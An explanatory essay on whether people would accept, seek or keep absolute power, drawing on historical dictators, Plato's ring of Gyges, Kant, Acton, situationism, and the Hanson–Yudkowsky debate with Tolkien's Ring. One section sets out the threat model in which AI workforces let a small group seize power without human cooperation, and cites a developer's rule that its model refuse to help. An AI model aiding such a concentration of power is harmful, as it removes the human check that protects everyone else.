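# Would People Take Absolute Power If Offered It? What They Say and What They Do

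## What the question asks

Absolute power is control over other people that no person, law or institution can check or take back. Moral philosophers have long asked whether anyone would turn it down, most famously in Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. The question is also empirical, and psychologists, economists and historians have gathered evidence on parts of it. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have taken it up because they think AI could let a very small group gain this kind of control.

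The most direct evidence is what people say about themselves. Leonard Read, a free-market writer who then managed the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce, gave a dinner for the economist Ludwig von Mises, a famous opponent of government control of the economy. In Read's account, which the Mises Institute has put online, a dozen or more guests listened to Mises until midnight. The last question was what he would do if he were dictator of the United States and could make any change he thought fit. Mises answered at once that he would abdicate. Liberty Fund's *Leonard Read on Ludwig von Mises as the economic dictator* reproduces Read's retelling of the story from a 1971 collection in Mises's honour. In it, Read treats the answer as a mark of wisdom, because he thought a man who understands how little he knows would decline to rule over others.

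Mises may well have meant his answer, but nobody ever offered him the country, so it was never tested. His answer is a stated refusal, meaning a person's claim that they would decline or give up absolute power. He was responding to a hypothetical choice, one that someone describes or imagines with nothing at stake, and the guests already shared his outlook. The economist Gordon Tullock gave the opposite answer. When a student asked what he wanted if he disliked democracy, he replied "Tullock as dictator!", according to FEE's *If I Were Dictator* (2011). Nobody takes that as a plan, and it is not obvious why Mises's more flattering joke should be taken more seriously.

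In fact, a stated refusal should probably count for less, because it is what listeners hope to hear. As an invented example, suppose half of all people would take absolute power, and that 95 percent of the true refusers and 80 percent of the takers say they would refuse. The takers might say so out of politeness, self-deception or strategy. Among everyone who says "I would refuse", about 46 percent would still take it, only four points below the original 50 percent. How much a stated refusal should change the estimate depends on the say-do gap, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Nobody can measure that gap directly for absolute power, because no researcher can offer it.

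### Accepting, pursuing, keeping and using

A second difficulty with Mises's answer is that only someone who already holds power can abdicate. The guest asked what he would do once in office, so strictly his answer was about giving up power he already had. Leonard Read stretched it to cover turning down an offer of power, but a person could easily do one without the other.

Accepting power means saying yes when someone else offers it. Bashar al-Asad trained as an eye doctor and was living in London when his older brother, their father's intended heir as ruler of Syria, died in a car accident in 1994. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the father then called Bashar home, Bashar entered a military academy and rose quickly, and the father spent his last years removing possible challengers. Bashar, who became president in July 2000, had to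 go along with this, but other people did most of the seeking for him.

Pursuing power means working to get it or to get more of it. Svolik's example is Joseph Stalin, who took office as first among equals and gradually gained power until his colleagues could no longer stop him. Keeping power means staying in office past the time set by a rule or a promise or, where no rule sets a date, not leaving. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century before he retired in 2008.

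Whether someone uses power well or badly is a separate question from all of these, and we could know exactly how a ruler came to office without knowing how he would use it. Nicolae Ceauşescu put Romania through nearly a decade of austerity and severe shortages of basic goods. When a crowd in Bucharest turned on him in December 1989, he first promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd.

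The same person can give different answers about accepting, pursuing and keeping power because the effort and the motives involved differ. Accepting an offer takes one word, while pursuing power usually takes years and means beating or harming rivals, so there must be many people who would accept an offer but would never try to get one. Some people may value power intrinsically, meaning that they want it apart from any money or results it brings. Others want it only for what they can do with it, and might fight hard for office, carry through one reform and then leave. Someone with no taste for ruling might still be moved by the lesser-evil argument, that one should take power because someone worse will take it otherwise. The same argument is also a reason to stay in office as long as a worse successor is waiting.

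Fear can also keep a ruler in power. Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements among the people at the top, who can always use violence to settle their disputes. A dictator who steps down in exchange for a promise of safety therefore has nobody to enforce it. Someone who took power reluctantly and sincerely expected to give it up could end up keeping it out of fear alone.

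### Why rulers have needed other people

None of these men quite had absolute power, because each of them depended on people who could have refused to help. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. The governed have the greater force because they outnumber their rulers, so Hume concluded that rulers depend entirely on opinion, meaning their subjects' belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. A Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade his own guards. Ruling by fear doesn't remove this dependence, because one man's bodily strength, Hume observed, reaches only a short distance. A tyrant whom a whole country fears must already have other people acting for him.

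Two centuries later, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) made much the same case about modern states in *Reflections on Violence*. She wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered slaveholders, who in her view dominated more through solidarity with one another than through better weapons. Arendt also cited the French crisis of 1968, when President Charles de Gaulle went in person to seek his generals' support and won it with concessions. She remarked that he would never have needed to leave Paris if he could simply have commanded them.

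Svolik's figures show how often this dependence has brought dictators down. He could establish what happened to 303 of the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process. Insiders, meaning members of the ruler's own circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205 of them, about 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16. Even Ceauşescu, one of the 32, lost his position when the army stopped using force against the protesters. He was arrested within three days and executed after a summary trial.

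A more recent example comes from South Korea, a democracy. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* recounts that on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of parliament. The soldiers hesitated as citizens blocked their way with bare hands, and the delay gave lawmakers time to gather, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. They voted the decree down, and martial law ended about six hours after it began. Based on the courts' findings so far, this was a self-coup, an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to gain or keep more power. South Korea's Supreme Court has upheld one seven-year prison sentence, as Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports. Yoon insists that the decree was lawful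 and has appealed a separate life sentence for rebellion. A ruling on that appeal is expected in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

Relying too heavily on cases like these would be a mistake, because Stalin needed thousands of helpers and got them. Svolik argues that a ruler's allies can restrain him only by threatening to remove him, and that the threat weakens whenever they are unsure a rebellion would succeed. While they hesitate, the ruler takes a little more power. If he gets away with it several times, they become too weak to stop him. Svolik expects this to happen rarely but regularly, and the rulers who manage it tend to last a long time. So a ruler's need for cooperation gives other people a chance to stop him, but they may not take it.

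Arendt allowed one exception to her rule, which was that robot soldiers might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She made this remark in passing in 1969, but the idea has since become a central worry in writing about advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends it from soldiers to the whole state. It argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and officials, and that AI that replaced people in those roles would weaken this incentive. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs something on that scale has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable, but a small group with a large enough AI workforce could do without their consent. *Preparing for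 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that almost all power in the world ends up with one country, company or person.

Some AI developers share the concern. Anthropic says in its guidelines for its AI model, Claude, that illegitimate seizures of power have always required many people to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to take part, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. In effect, Anthropic is trying to preserve the check that soldiers provide when they hesitate to obey. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic can change the instruction.

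Whether this will happen is uncertain. Many people expect that within about a decade, leading AI projects will be running millions of copies of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. But 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Rival developers might keep pace with one another, competition might make strong models available to everyone, and most people who are powerful today would stand to lose if one group pulled ahead. Still, a few people may come to hold something close to absolute power, which makes the question Read's guest asked over dinner a more practical one. Some of the people who may hold that power have already been asked what they would do with it.

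### What the evidence can measure

A sensible way to predict what someone will do is to start from a base rate, the share of people in a comparable position who did the same thing. But it can be hard to find the right comparison group. Svolik's 68 percent, for instance, is the share of dictators who fell to their own colleagues, counting only those who neither died in office of natural causes nor left by the rules. It is therefore not the chance that any given dictator will fall that way. The problem is worse for accepting power, because history records people who seize a country, but those who quietly let the chance pass may leave no record that they had it. No one can say how many of them there have been.

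Rulers also differ from other people before they take office. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who seeks and wins power, not from holding it. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* notes that some people may rise because they are willing to break with convention. If so, the conduct of dictators is a poor guide to what a randomly chosen schoolteacher would do with a country. Nor can we learn much from a survey of schoolteachers about the sort of person who ends up running a country or an AI company.

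Each kind of evidence is therefore useful for something different. Surveys can offer thousands of people absolute power, but only hypothetically, so they measure how many people say they would refuse it. Self-prediction experiments ask people what they would do in a situation, then put them, or others like them, in it. This properly measures the gap between what people say and what they do, but for much smaller temptations. In other experiments, participants can give up real money for control over someone else's choices or earnings. These are the clearest test of whether people value power for itself, but the control is slight and the experimenter decides when it ends.

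Rulers faced higher stakes than laboratory subjects do, but their record mostly shows how people keep and use power, and it is subject to the selection effect. The conduct of AI company leaders matters most for the practical question. But there are only a handful of them, they have obvious reasons to sound reassuring, and so far courts, investors and governments have been able to overrule them.

Nobody in this evidence has held absolute power. Stalin may have come closest among Svolik's examples, since only a stroke ended his rule, but even he ruled through other people. Any conclusion about absolute power therefore has to be extrapolated from limited power, and it is not obvious in which direction the extrapolation would be wrong. Removing the last check would remove the fear of punishment, which presumably keeps some people honest, but it would also remove the fear of being overthrown,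 which has been one of the main reasons rulers cling to office and crush their rivals.

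## Philosophers on whether a just person would refuse

Plato used a story to ask how people would act without the fear of punishment. In his *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, a young Athenian named Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges. An earthquake opens the ground where the shepherd's flock is grazing, and in the chasm he finds a corpse wearing a gold ring. When he turns the ring's setting inwards, he becomes invisible. Once he is sure the ring works, he gets himself a place among the king's messengers, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

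Glaucon says he doesn't accept the moral he draws from this. He has heard many people defend injustice, so he makes the best case for it himself because he wants Socrates to refute it.

### Glaucon's argument

The argument, at 358e–360d in the standard page numbering, has roughly these steps:

1. Wronging others is naturally good for the person who does it and being wronged is bad, but the harm of being wronged is greater than the gain from doing wrong.
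2. People who cannot do the one and escape the other therefore agree to do neither, and they call this agreement justice.
3. Anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would have no reason to join the agreement.
4. A ring of invisibility would make its owner safe in this way.
5. So if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked.
6. So nobody is just willingly, and people behave justly only under constraint.
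7. What is more, they are right to want to do wrong, because injustice really does pay better for anyone who can get away with it.

Step 5 is a prediction about what people would do, while step 7 is a claim about what it would be rational for them to do. Either could be true without the other. People often do things that are bad for them, so everyone might misuse the ring and end up worse off. Or the ring might really benefit its owner, and decent people would still refuse it out of habit.

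Glaucon offers very little support for his prediction that a just man with the ring would give way. He imagines giving the ring to both men and asks Socrates to follow them and see where their desires lead. Because Glaucon is choosing on the just man's behalf, the example will mostly persuade people who already expect him to give way. One owner of the ring who behaved well would refute the prediction, but it can't be tested that way because the ring is imaginary.

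Step 6 also does not follow from step 5. Suppose the just man does start stealing once he is invisible. He may have been pretending to be just while waiting for a safe opportunity, or he may have sincerely cared about justice and found the temptation too strong. Glaucon treats these cases as the same, but the difference matters when we judge a stated refusal, because the sincere man told the truth about his intentions and was wrong only about what he would do.

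The story also treats small and large temptations alike, though someone who would steal fruit from a market stall might still refuse to murder a king. Nobody offered the shepherd a kingdom, so his story is about pursuing power, not accepting it. The ring protects its owner only by hiding him, and he still has a reputation to lose, while someone with absolute power could do wrong openly.

Glaucon adds that if a man with the ring refused to do wrong, everyone who noticed would privately think him a pitiable fool. They would still praise him in front of one another, because each fears becoming a victim. If Glaucon is right, people who would take power and people who would refuse it have the same reason to speak well of refusing, so we could not tell from what people say whether they would refuse.

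Even that would only be a reason to disregard the refusal and return to the estimate one had before hearing it. If that estimate was that three people in ten would take absolute power, it is still three in ten. To conclude that the speaker would probably take power, one also needs a reason to think that most people in that position would, and Glaucon offers only his prediction that they would.

Adeimantus, who takes up the argument after his brother Glaucon, makes exceptions for people whose nature is so godlike that injustice disgusts them and for people who have come to know that justice is best. He says that nobody else is willingly just.

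### Which claim Socrates answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, the brothers challenge Socrates to show that it is always better to be just, even when everyone scorns the just man and rewards the unjust one. His answer takes up most of the dialogue.

Book IX is the part of Plato's Republic that bears most directly on absolute power. In it, Socrates describes the life of a tyrant, whose appetites rule him and are never satisfied, and who has flatterers but no friends. Socrates compares him to a rich man with fifty slaves. In the city the man has nothing to fear, because every other citizen would come to his defence. But if a god carried him off with his family and slaves to a wilderness where no free man could help him, he would soon be so afraid for his life that he would have to flatter his slaves and promise them their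 freedom.

This is close to Hume's point that an emperor has to persuade his own guards. But the master is afraid only because the slaves could overpower him. A ruler whose power really was absolute would have no such fear, and Socrates could then claim only that unlimited power feeds desires that make a person wretched. That may be true of only some people, and Glaucon could reasonably ask for evidence.

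In Book X of the Republic (612b), Plato has Socrates say that justice has turned out to be the best thing for the soul, and that the soul ought to act justly whether or not it has the ring of Gyges. This answers step 7, the claim that injustice is to one's advantage. It doesn't answer step 5, because someone could agree with Socrates about what the soul ought to do and still expect nearly everyone to misuse the ring.

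Even someone whom Socrates had convinced might still use the ring, because in the *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, appetite can move a person against their own reason. Adding that people always do what they think best might link the first claim to the second, but Socrates holds that view in another dialogue, the *Protagoras*.

In Book I, Plato has Socrates predict that nobody will willingly take office without some kind of pay, because a ruler who does the job properly works for the good of the people he rules. This is a reason to decline only for someone who intends to do the job properly.

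Plato himself seems to have been pessimistic. The *Republic* ends with a myth in which dead souls choose their next lives. The man who draws the first lot immediately chooses the greatest tyranny without examining it, and only then discovers that he is fated to eat his own children. In his previous life he had lived decently in a well-ordered city, but from habit and without philosophy. DiRado, in *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times*, takes this to mean that Plato thought such virtue unreliable, because it depends on the laws and customs around a person and has no foundation once those are gone. On this reading, Plato comes close to accepting Glaucon's prediction for most respectable people.

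In the same myth, the soul of Odysseus draws the last lot. The memory of his troubles has cured him of ambition, and he spends a long time looking for the life of a private citizen who minds his own business. He says he would have chosen it even if he had gone first. Plato seems to believe him, but the claim was never fully tested, because someone else had already taken the greatest tyranny.

### Rousseau, Kant and Acton

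In the sixth walk of his *Reveries of the Solitary Walker*, which he wrote in the last two years of his life, Jean-Jacques Rousseau recalls daydreaming about what he would do with Gyges' ring. He thinks power and freedom make people good and weakness makes them wicked, so at first he expects that he would have wanted nothing except to see everyone happy. But being able to go anywhere unseen would have exposed him to one temptation, which he doesn't name, that he might not have resisted, and he cannot tell where he would have ended up after giving in to it. All things considered, he decides, he had better throw the ring away before it leads him into some folly.

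Rousseau refuses the ring because he distrusts himself, a reason that is easier to believe than a claim to virtue because it is less flattering. Earlier in the same walk, he admits that he does good readily when he feels like it but finds it almost impossible to act from duty against his inclinations. This admission is more damaging, because if the ring changed what he wanted, he would have little else to hold him back. His daydream also shows how these forecasts can go wrong. He imagined a long list of good uses for the ring before he thought of the bad one, and would have decided to keep it if he had stopped a paragraph earlier.

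In the Second Supplement to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rejects Plato's hope that philosophers might become kings. He neither expects nor wishes for this, because holding power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". If he is right, a promise to keep power only while it does good is worth very little, because a ruler who still means well could lose the ability to see when he ought to leave. But Kant states this in a single clause and gives no argument for it, and "inevitably" is a strong word for something he hadn't tried to measure.

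Kant's solution does not depend on anyone's character. He says that even a race of devils could organise a state, as long as they could think. Each of them would want laws for his own protection but would secretly want to exempt himself, so the constitution has to set their selfish aims against one another until they behave as if they had none. Kant accepts much of what Glaucon says about constraint but does not find it shameful. His solution cannot restrain someone with absolute power, whom by definition nobody can oppose.

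Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, reads the passage about philosophers as the start of a gradual reform toward such a constitution. Rulers first let philosophers speak and learn from them in secret, then extend the same freedom to all citizens, and finally give up the power to make laws. The last step requires a ruler to hand over power willingly, and Kant himself mentions the objection that a ruler who has power won't let the people prescribe laws for him.

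In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), two historians disagree about how historians should judge popes. Mandell Creighton thought that people in authority deserved some allowance for their position. Lord Acton replied on 5 April that any presumption should go against holders of power and should increase as their power increases. His reply contains the most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The words "tends to", which people often drop when they shorten the sentence to "power corrupts", leave room for ordinary rulers who stay honest. The second half has no such qualification, so taken literally it means that nobody with absolute power stays honest.

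Acton adds that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. So he blames both the kind of person who becomes powerful and the effect of power on them, which later experiments have tried to separate. His evidence comes from history, and he names Henry VIII, Cromwell, Louis XIV and more than a dozen others. All of them used the power or influence they had, so the list cannot show how many people would decline power.

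In his reply, Creighton conceded that people in power almost always have lower morals than the mass of people. But he saw them as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power", whose positions also limited what they could do. He meant this as a plea for mercy. It should also worry anyone who is confident they would refuse power, because ordinary decency is not much protection if ordinary people did these things under temptation.

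### Character, luck and changed values

More recent philosophers have given reasons to distrust even people's sincere forecasts of their own conduct. The most disputed is situationism, the view that people's situations explain more of the differences in their behaviour than their characters do. Doris's *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) begins with a 1972 experiment in which the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin slot of a phone booth for some callers but not others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in their path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her pick them up, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

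Doris infers from this and similar studies that people typically lack virtues, such as compassion or honesty, that hold up across very different situations. Instead, they have narrower dispositions, such as being helpful after a small piece of luck. Gilbert Harman goes further in the abstract of a 1999 paper (reproduced on PhilArchive), where he says there is no evidence that people have character traits of the relevant kind at all, and that we believe in them because we overlook the influence of circumstances. If Doris is right, someone who has turned down a promotion, or handed over the chair of a committee on time, has shown how they behave with small powers in familiar settings, which is weak evidence of what they would do if given control of a country.

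Critics have attacked the experiments as well as the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), researchers had trouble replicating the dime study, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping. Very few psychologists today would endorse the movement's original claims. People may also behave better in real life than in laboratories. In one laboratory study, only 7 percent of participants sitting with a stranger who did nothing tried to help a woman who had apparently been hurt in the next room. But when Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera recordings of 219 aggressive incidents in public places, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about 91 percent of them. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the average incident had about 16 bystanders. Clarke, in *The fundamental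 attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, argues that the laboratory effects Harman relies on may not be common in everyday judgements of other people.

Defenders of virtue most often reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought, so unsurprisingly most people in an experiment don't show it. A review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that he never denied that some people have firm characters, but also criticizes him for giving no satisfactory account of what counts as a situation. That is a problem here because nobody knows whether an offer of absolute power resembles any situation psychologists have studied.

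Still, the rarity of virtue gives little reason to believe someone who says they would refuse. Suppose one person in fifty has the character to refuse, and nearly all fifty say they would. A listener can't tell which one to believe. Situationism therefore supports doubting even a sincere statement of refusal. It would support concluding that the person would accept only if we already knew that most people do, because Doris's rule is to predict that a person will do roughly what most others would do in the same situation, and nobody knows how many people would accept absolute power.

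Doris also advises people to avoid situations that would tempt them. He imagines a married person whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by a colleague after a long flirtation. A sensible person would stay at home because, although they value fidelity, they doubt they will act on it after a few glasses of wine. Rousseau treated the ring in the same way. If this is right, "I would turn it down" deserves more trust than "I would accept it and use it well", because the person who turns power down never has to resist the temptations of having it. Rachana Kamtekar objects that people cannot always avoid bad situations. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this objection unfair to Doris, but it does apply to someone who inherits power or already has it.

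In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel observes that we judge people for what they do in the circumstances they happen to face. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who moved from Germany to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived quietly there, might have become such an officer if he had stayed. Most people who say they would refuse absolute power are like the man in Argentina, in that their clean record may only reflect that they never had the chance to abuse such power.

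In Book IX of Plato's Republic, Socrates says that the most miserable man is one with a tyrant's temperament who has the bad luck to become an actual tyrant. In private life he might have done comparatively little harm, and his neighbours might never have learned what he was capable of.

Nagel's argument gives a reason to doubt a person's claim that they would refuse power, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. An untested person could be a tyrant who never got the opportunity, but could equally be someone who would have refused. Some critics, including Norvin Richards, reply that this kind of luck affects only what others can find out about a person, not what the person deserves. Even if they are right about blame, the doubt remains, because it concerns whether others can find out if the person would really refuse.

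L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem that would remain even for someone with a firm character. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child or, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. A person deciding whether to have such an experience cannot use the usual method of comparing how good each outcome would be, because they cannot know beforehand what the new life would be like or say whether their old preferences or their new ones should count.

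Absolute power would probably be an experience of this kind. If so, Paul's argument barely affects a plain refusal, since someone who turns power down acts on their present values and never has the experience. It does undermine the statement "I would take it, put things right and then step down", because the person who had to keep that promise might by then care little about it. But this too is only a reason for doubt, since power could leave someone wanting more of it or tired of ruling, and the argument doesn't favour either outcome.

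People facing a new experience can often learn from those who have had it, as prospective parents do, though Paul argues that what is true of other people on average may not be true of the person choosing. Someone offered absolute power has nobody to ask, and the selection effect makes ordinary rulers a poor substitute. Paul suggests choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. That may be reasonable for a prospective parent, but it is a bad reason to take absolute power, because everyone else would have to live with the result.

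## Taking power for good reasons

Someone who dislikes ruling over others may still take absolute power to keep it from somebody worse, so even a sincere refusal is less reliable than it sounds. A person who says "I would never want that kind of power" may mean it and still take the power if a rival seems close to getting it.

In December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the argument unusually frankly in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected their posts. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to soon be able to take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely, while Yudkowsky expected it and was working out what values such an AI ought to have.

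### Hanson's answer

Hanson had warned that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them". On 15 December, Yudkowsky replied by asking Hanson how, if somebody handed him unlimited power, he would use it without taking over the world.

Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing, the obvious answer, is also a choice, because someone who could cure every disease but doesn't has in effect decided that the sick will stay sick. He would still say that people who did nothing for fear of destroying the world had done the right thing, and that murderers were to blame for their own murders. But he thought there were better things to do with unlimited power.

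He also pointed out that unlimited power takes away most of the excuses rulers give. A ruler whom nobody can threaten has no need to crush enemies or spy on subjects, so one who did these things anyway would be a tyrant who enjoys power. This is a good test for someone who already has absolute power, but it is less useful for judging someone still trying to get it, who has real enemies and can offer all the usual excuses.

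Hanson answered with a scene that recalls J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. A dozen people stand around a ring on a pedestal, and the ring makes its owner all-powerful. If Hanson believed that the group couldn't make a deal and that someone was about to grab the ring, he would ask whether he would use it better than that person. "If I think I'd do a better job, yes, I grab it," he said. He accepted that the others might kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and then ask for advice.

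Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had answered a different question. He had asked what Hanson would do with the ring after someone handed it to him. Hanson would say only that he advised "no sudden moves" and couldn't know what he would conclude until he had thought about it.

So Hanson knew when he would take power but had very little idea how he would use it. That is a problem because "I'd do a better job" is a claim about how he would use it. He might reasonably expect to do better than Stalin without a detailed plan, but the other people around the pedestal could also expect to do better than him. Advice would help only if he followed it. Someone who controlled a superintelligence could ask it for advice, as the AI researcher Seth Herd expects them to, but nobody could make them follow it.

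### When the argument favours taking power

A simple inequality makes the reasoning easier to check. Let V(self) be how good the world would be, in a person's own estimation, if they took absolute power. Let V(rival) be how good it would be if a rival took it, and V(nobody) how good it would be if nobody did. Finally, let q be the chance that a rival will take power if this person holds back. The person should then take power if

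V(self) > q V(rival) + (1 − q) V(nobody)

The right-hand side is the expected value of holding back. Suppose V(nobody) is 100 and V(rival) is 20, so holding back is worth 100 − 80q. Someone who values their own rule at 60 takes power only if q exceeds 0.5, while someone who flatters themselves and values it at 80 does so once q exceeds 0.25.

Neither person is power-hungry in the usual sense, since both would be happiest if nobody had absolute power. But overrating one's own rule by 20 points halves the threat it takes to make someone act. Thinking worse of the rival also lowers this threshold. If the person at 60 values the rival's rule at −20 instead of 20, the threshold falls from a half to a third.

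Someone who valued their own rule at 110 would take power even if q were zero, because they would think their rule better than having no absolute ruler, not just the lesser evil. Yudkowsky's point about doing nothing can lead to this conclusion. The more suffering someone blames on leaving the world alone, the lower they will set V(nobody), and the easier it is for them to decide that their own rule would be an improvement.

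The inequality leaves out the chance of failure, but Hanson recognised that he might die in the attempt. Suppose the person at 60 has an 80 percent chance of success, and failure would start a war that makes the world worth 0. The attempt is then worth 48, and q has to exceed 0.65 for the attempt to make sense. People who overrate how well they would rule probably also overrate their chances of winning, so allowing for failure may do little to restrain them.

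### How suspicion spreads

The value of q depends on what other people are likely to do, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose that each of Hanson's dozen people thinks any one of the others has a 5 percent chance of grabbing the ring. Even with this little distrust, the chance that at least one of the 11 others will grab it is about 43 percent, if they act independently. That is high enough to lead someone who values their own rule at 80 to grab the ring, but not someone who values it at 60.

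Now suppose everyone realises this and thinks each of the others has a one in ten chance of being a person at 80, who will therefore grab the ring. The chance that somebody will grab it rises to about 82 percent, so the people at 60 should try to grab it too. All 12 then go for the ring, although each of them would have preferred that nobody had it. By then their fears are accurate, because the others are about to grab it.

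If they had first put the chance at 2 percent each, q would have been about 20 percent, and nobody at 60 or 80 would have had a reason to move. So a small difference in how much people trust one another at the start can decide whether anyone tries to take power. The founders of OpenAI later reasoned similarly about a rival laboratory.

The way people describe a contest can also change q. Hanson made this point in a post of 29 November 2008, summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Total Tech Wars*. He advised against describing AI as a big win for its developers and a big loss for everyone else, because if people believe this, the developers may end up in an all-out fight. But if one group really could take over, people who never hear about the danger can't do anything to prevent it.

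A rival's promise not to take power ought to lower q, but not by much if everyone makes the same promise and nobody can check it. An enforceable agreement would lower it more. Yudkowsky listed such agreements among the things that could keep one competitor from dominating the rest. He also observed that competitors who don't want a superior position probably won't reach one. Because of this selection effect, the people closest to absolute power are likely to be less reluctant than average to take it.

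### Gandalf's refusal

In *The Lord of the Rings*, the hobbit Frodo offers a ring of great power to the wizard Gandalf. The lesser-evil argument seems to favour accepting, because the rival is the Dark Lord Sauron, who made the Ring and is hunting for it. Gandalf refuses to take it, even just to keep it safe and unused. He explains that the Ring would reach his heart through "pity for weakness and the desire of strength to do good", as quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Quotations from Tolkien's The Lord of the Rings*. In the longer version quoted by the Valar Guild, he adds that the Ring would gain more power over him than it gave him.

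Gandalf is afraid of his own good intentions. Council of Elrond's *The One Ring* reproduces a similar argument by Elrond, an elf lord, that any of the Wise who used the Ring to overthrow Sauron would end up on Sauron's throne.

Tolkien went further in a letter to a reader, the Tolkien Estate's *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963* (1963), writing that Gandalf as master of the Ring would have been "far worse than Sauron". Gandalf would have remained righteous, but self-righteous, and would have kept arranging everything for his subjects' benefit according to his own wisdom. If that is right, V(self) is lower than V(rival), and no value of q could justify taking the Ring. Most people would find it hard to believe that they would rule worse than a rival, especially one anything like Sauron.

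Tolkien also thought a ruler could go wrong for a long time without noticing. He wrote that if Frodo had kept the Ring, his commands would at first still have had to seem to him good and for the benefit of others. Kant warned of the same danger when he remarked that power corrupts judgment.

Tolkien invented a ring that corrupts its owner, so his story is no evidence that real power corrupts. But it does show that the inequality can leave out an option, in this case destroying the Ring. Gandalf's side chooses to do that, which surprises Sauron. He judges everyone by their desire for power and can't imagine that anyone would refuse it, so in effect he overestimates q.

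The letter also suggests when a refusal is most likely to last. The elf Galadriel turns the Ring down, and Tolkien says she could because she had already thought about it and made her decision. Frodo means to destroy the Ring, but after carrying it for months, he claims it for himself at the last moment. Tolkien thought nobody could have resisted by then. Real people may also find it easier to decline an offer they had prepared for than to give up something they had held for a long time.

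### Yudkowsky's rule

Two months before his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky had suggested an evolutionary reason why real people might resemble Gandalf with the Ring. Among our ancestors, a man who gained power could use it to take more wives and feed his children better, so he left more descendants. But nobody would follow a man who announced this plan, and people aren't very good at lying. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the current leaders are corrupt and that they would do better. Once in charge, they find they enjoy power, and there always seems to be a good reason to keep it.

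On this account, the young revolutionary is telling the truth about his intentions but doesn't know how he will react to power. If so, what people say and what they do could differ greatly without any hypocrisy, and we could infer little from someone's sincerity about what they would do.

Yudkowsky says he was once tempted by power. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and he was drafting his own account of the experience. It occurred to him that he could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade, but he resisted the temptation without much trouble.

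One anecdote is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky admitted that his theory might look like a just-so story. He also noted that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to hold down anyone who rises too far above the rest, which is a problem for the theory. One reader objected that Hitler and Stalin seem to have used their power to gain more power and hurt their enemies, and much less for personal luxuries. Another suggested that some rulers' ideals may have been harmful from the start. The theory describes one way that power could corrupt well-meaning people, but not how many people it would affect.

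Yudkowsky (2008) drew a practical conclusion the next day in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which compares the human mind to a computer with "corrupted hardware". If people tend to feel that they should seize power whether or not it would do any good, the feeling is poor evidence that they should. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one would-be ruler in ten would improve things. If 95 percent of those who would improve things and 80 percent of those who wouldn't feel sure that they would, only about 12 percent of those who feel sure are right.

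Yudkowsky therefore proposed a seemingly contradictory rule: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He considered saying "even when it seems to benefit the tribe", but expected people to reply that their seizing power really would benefit it.

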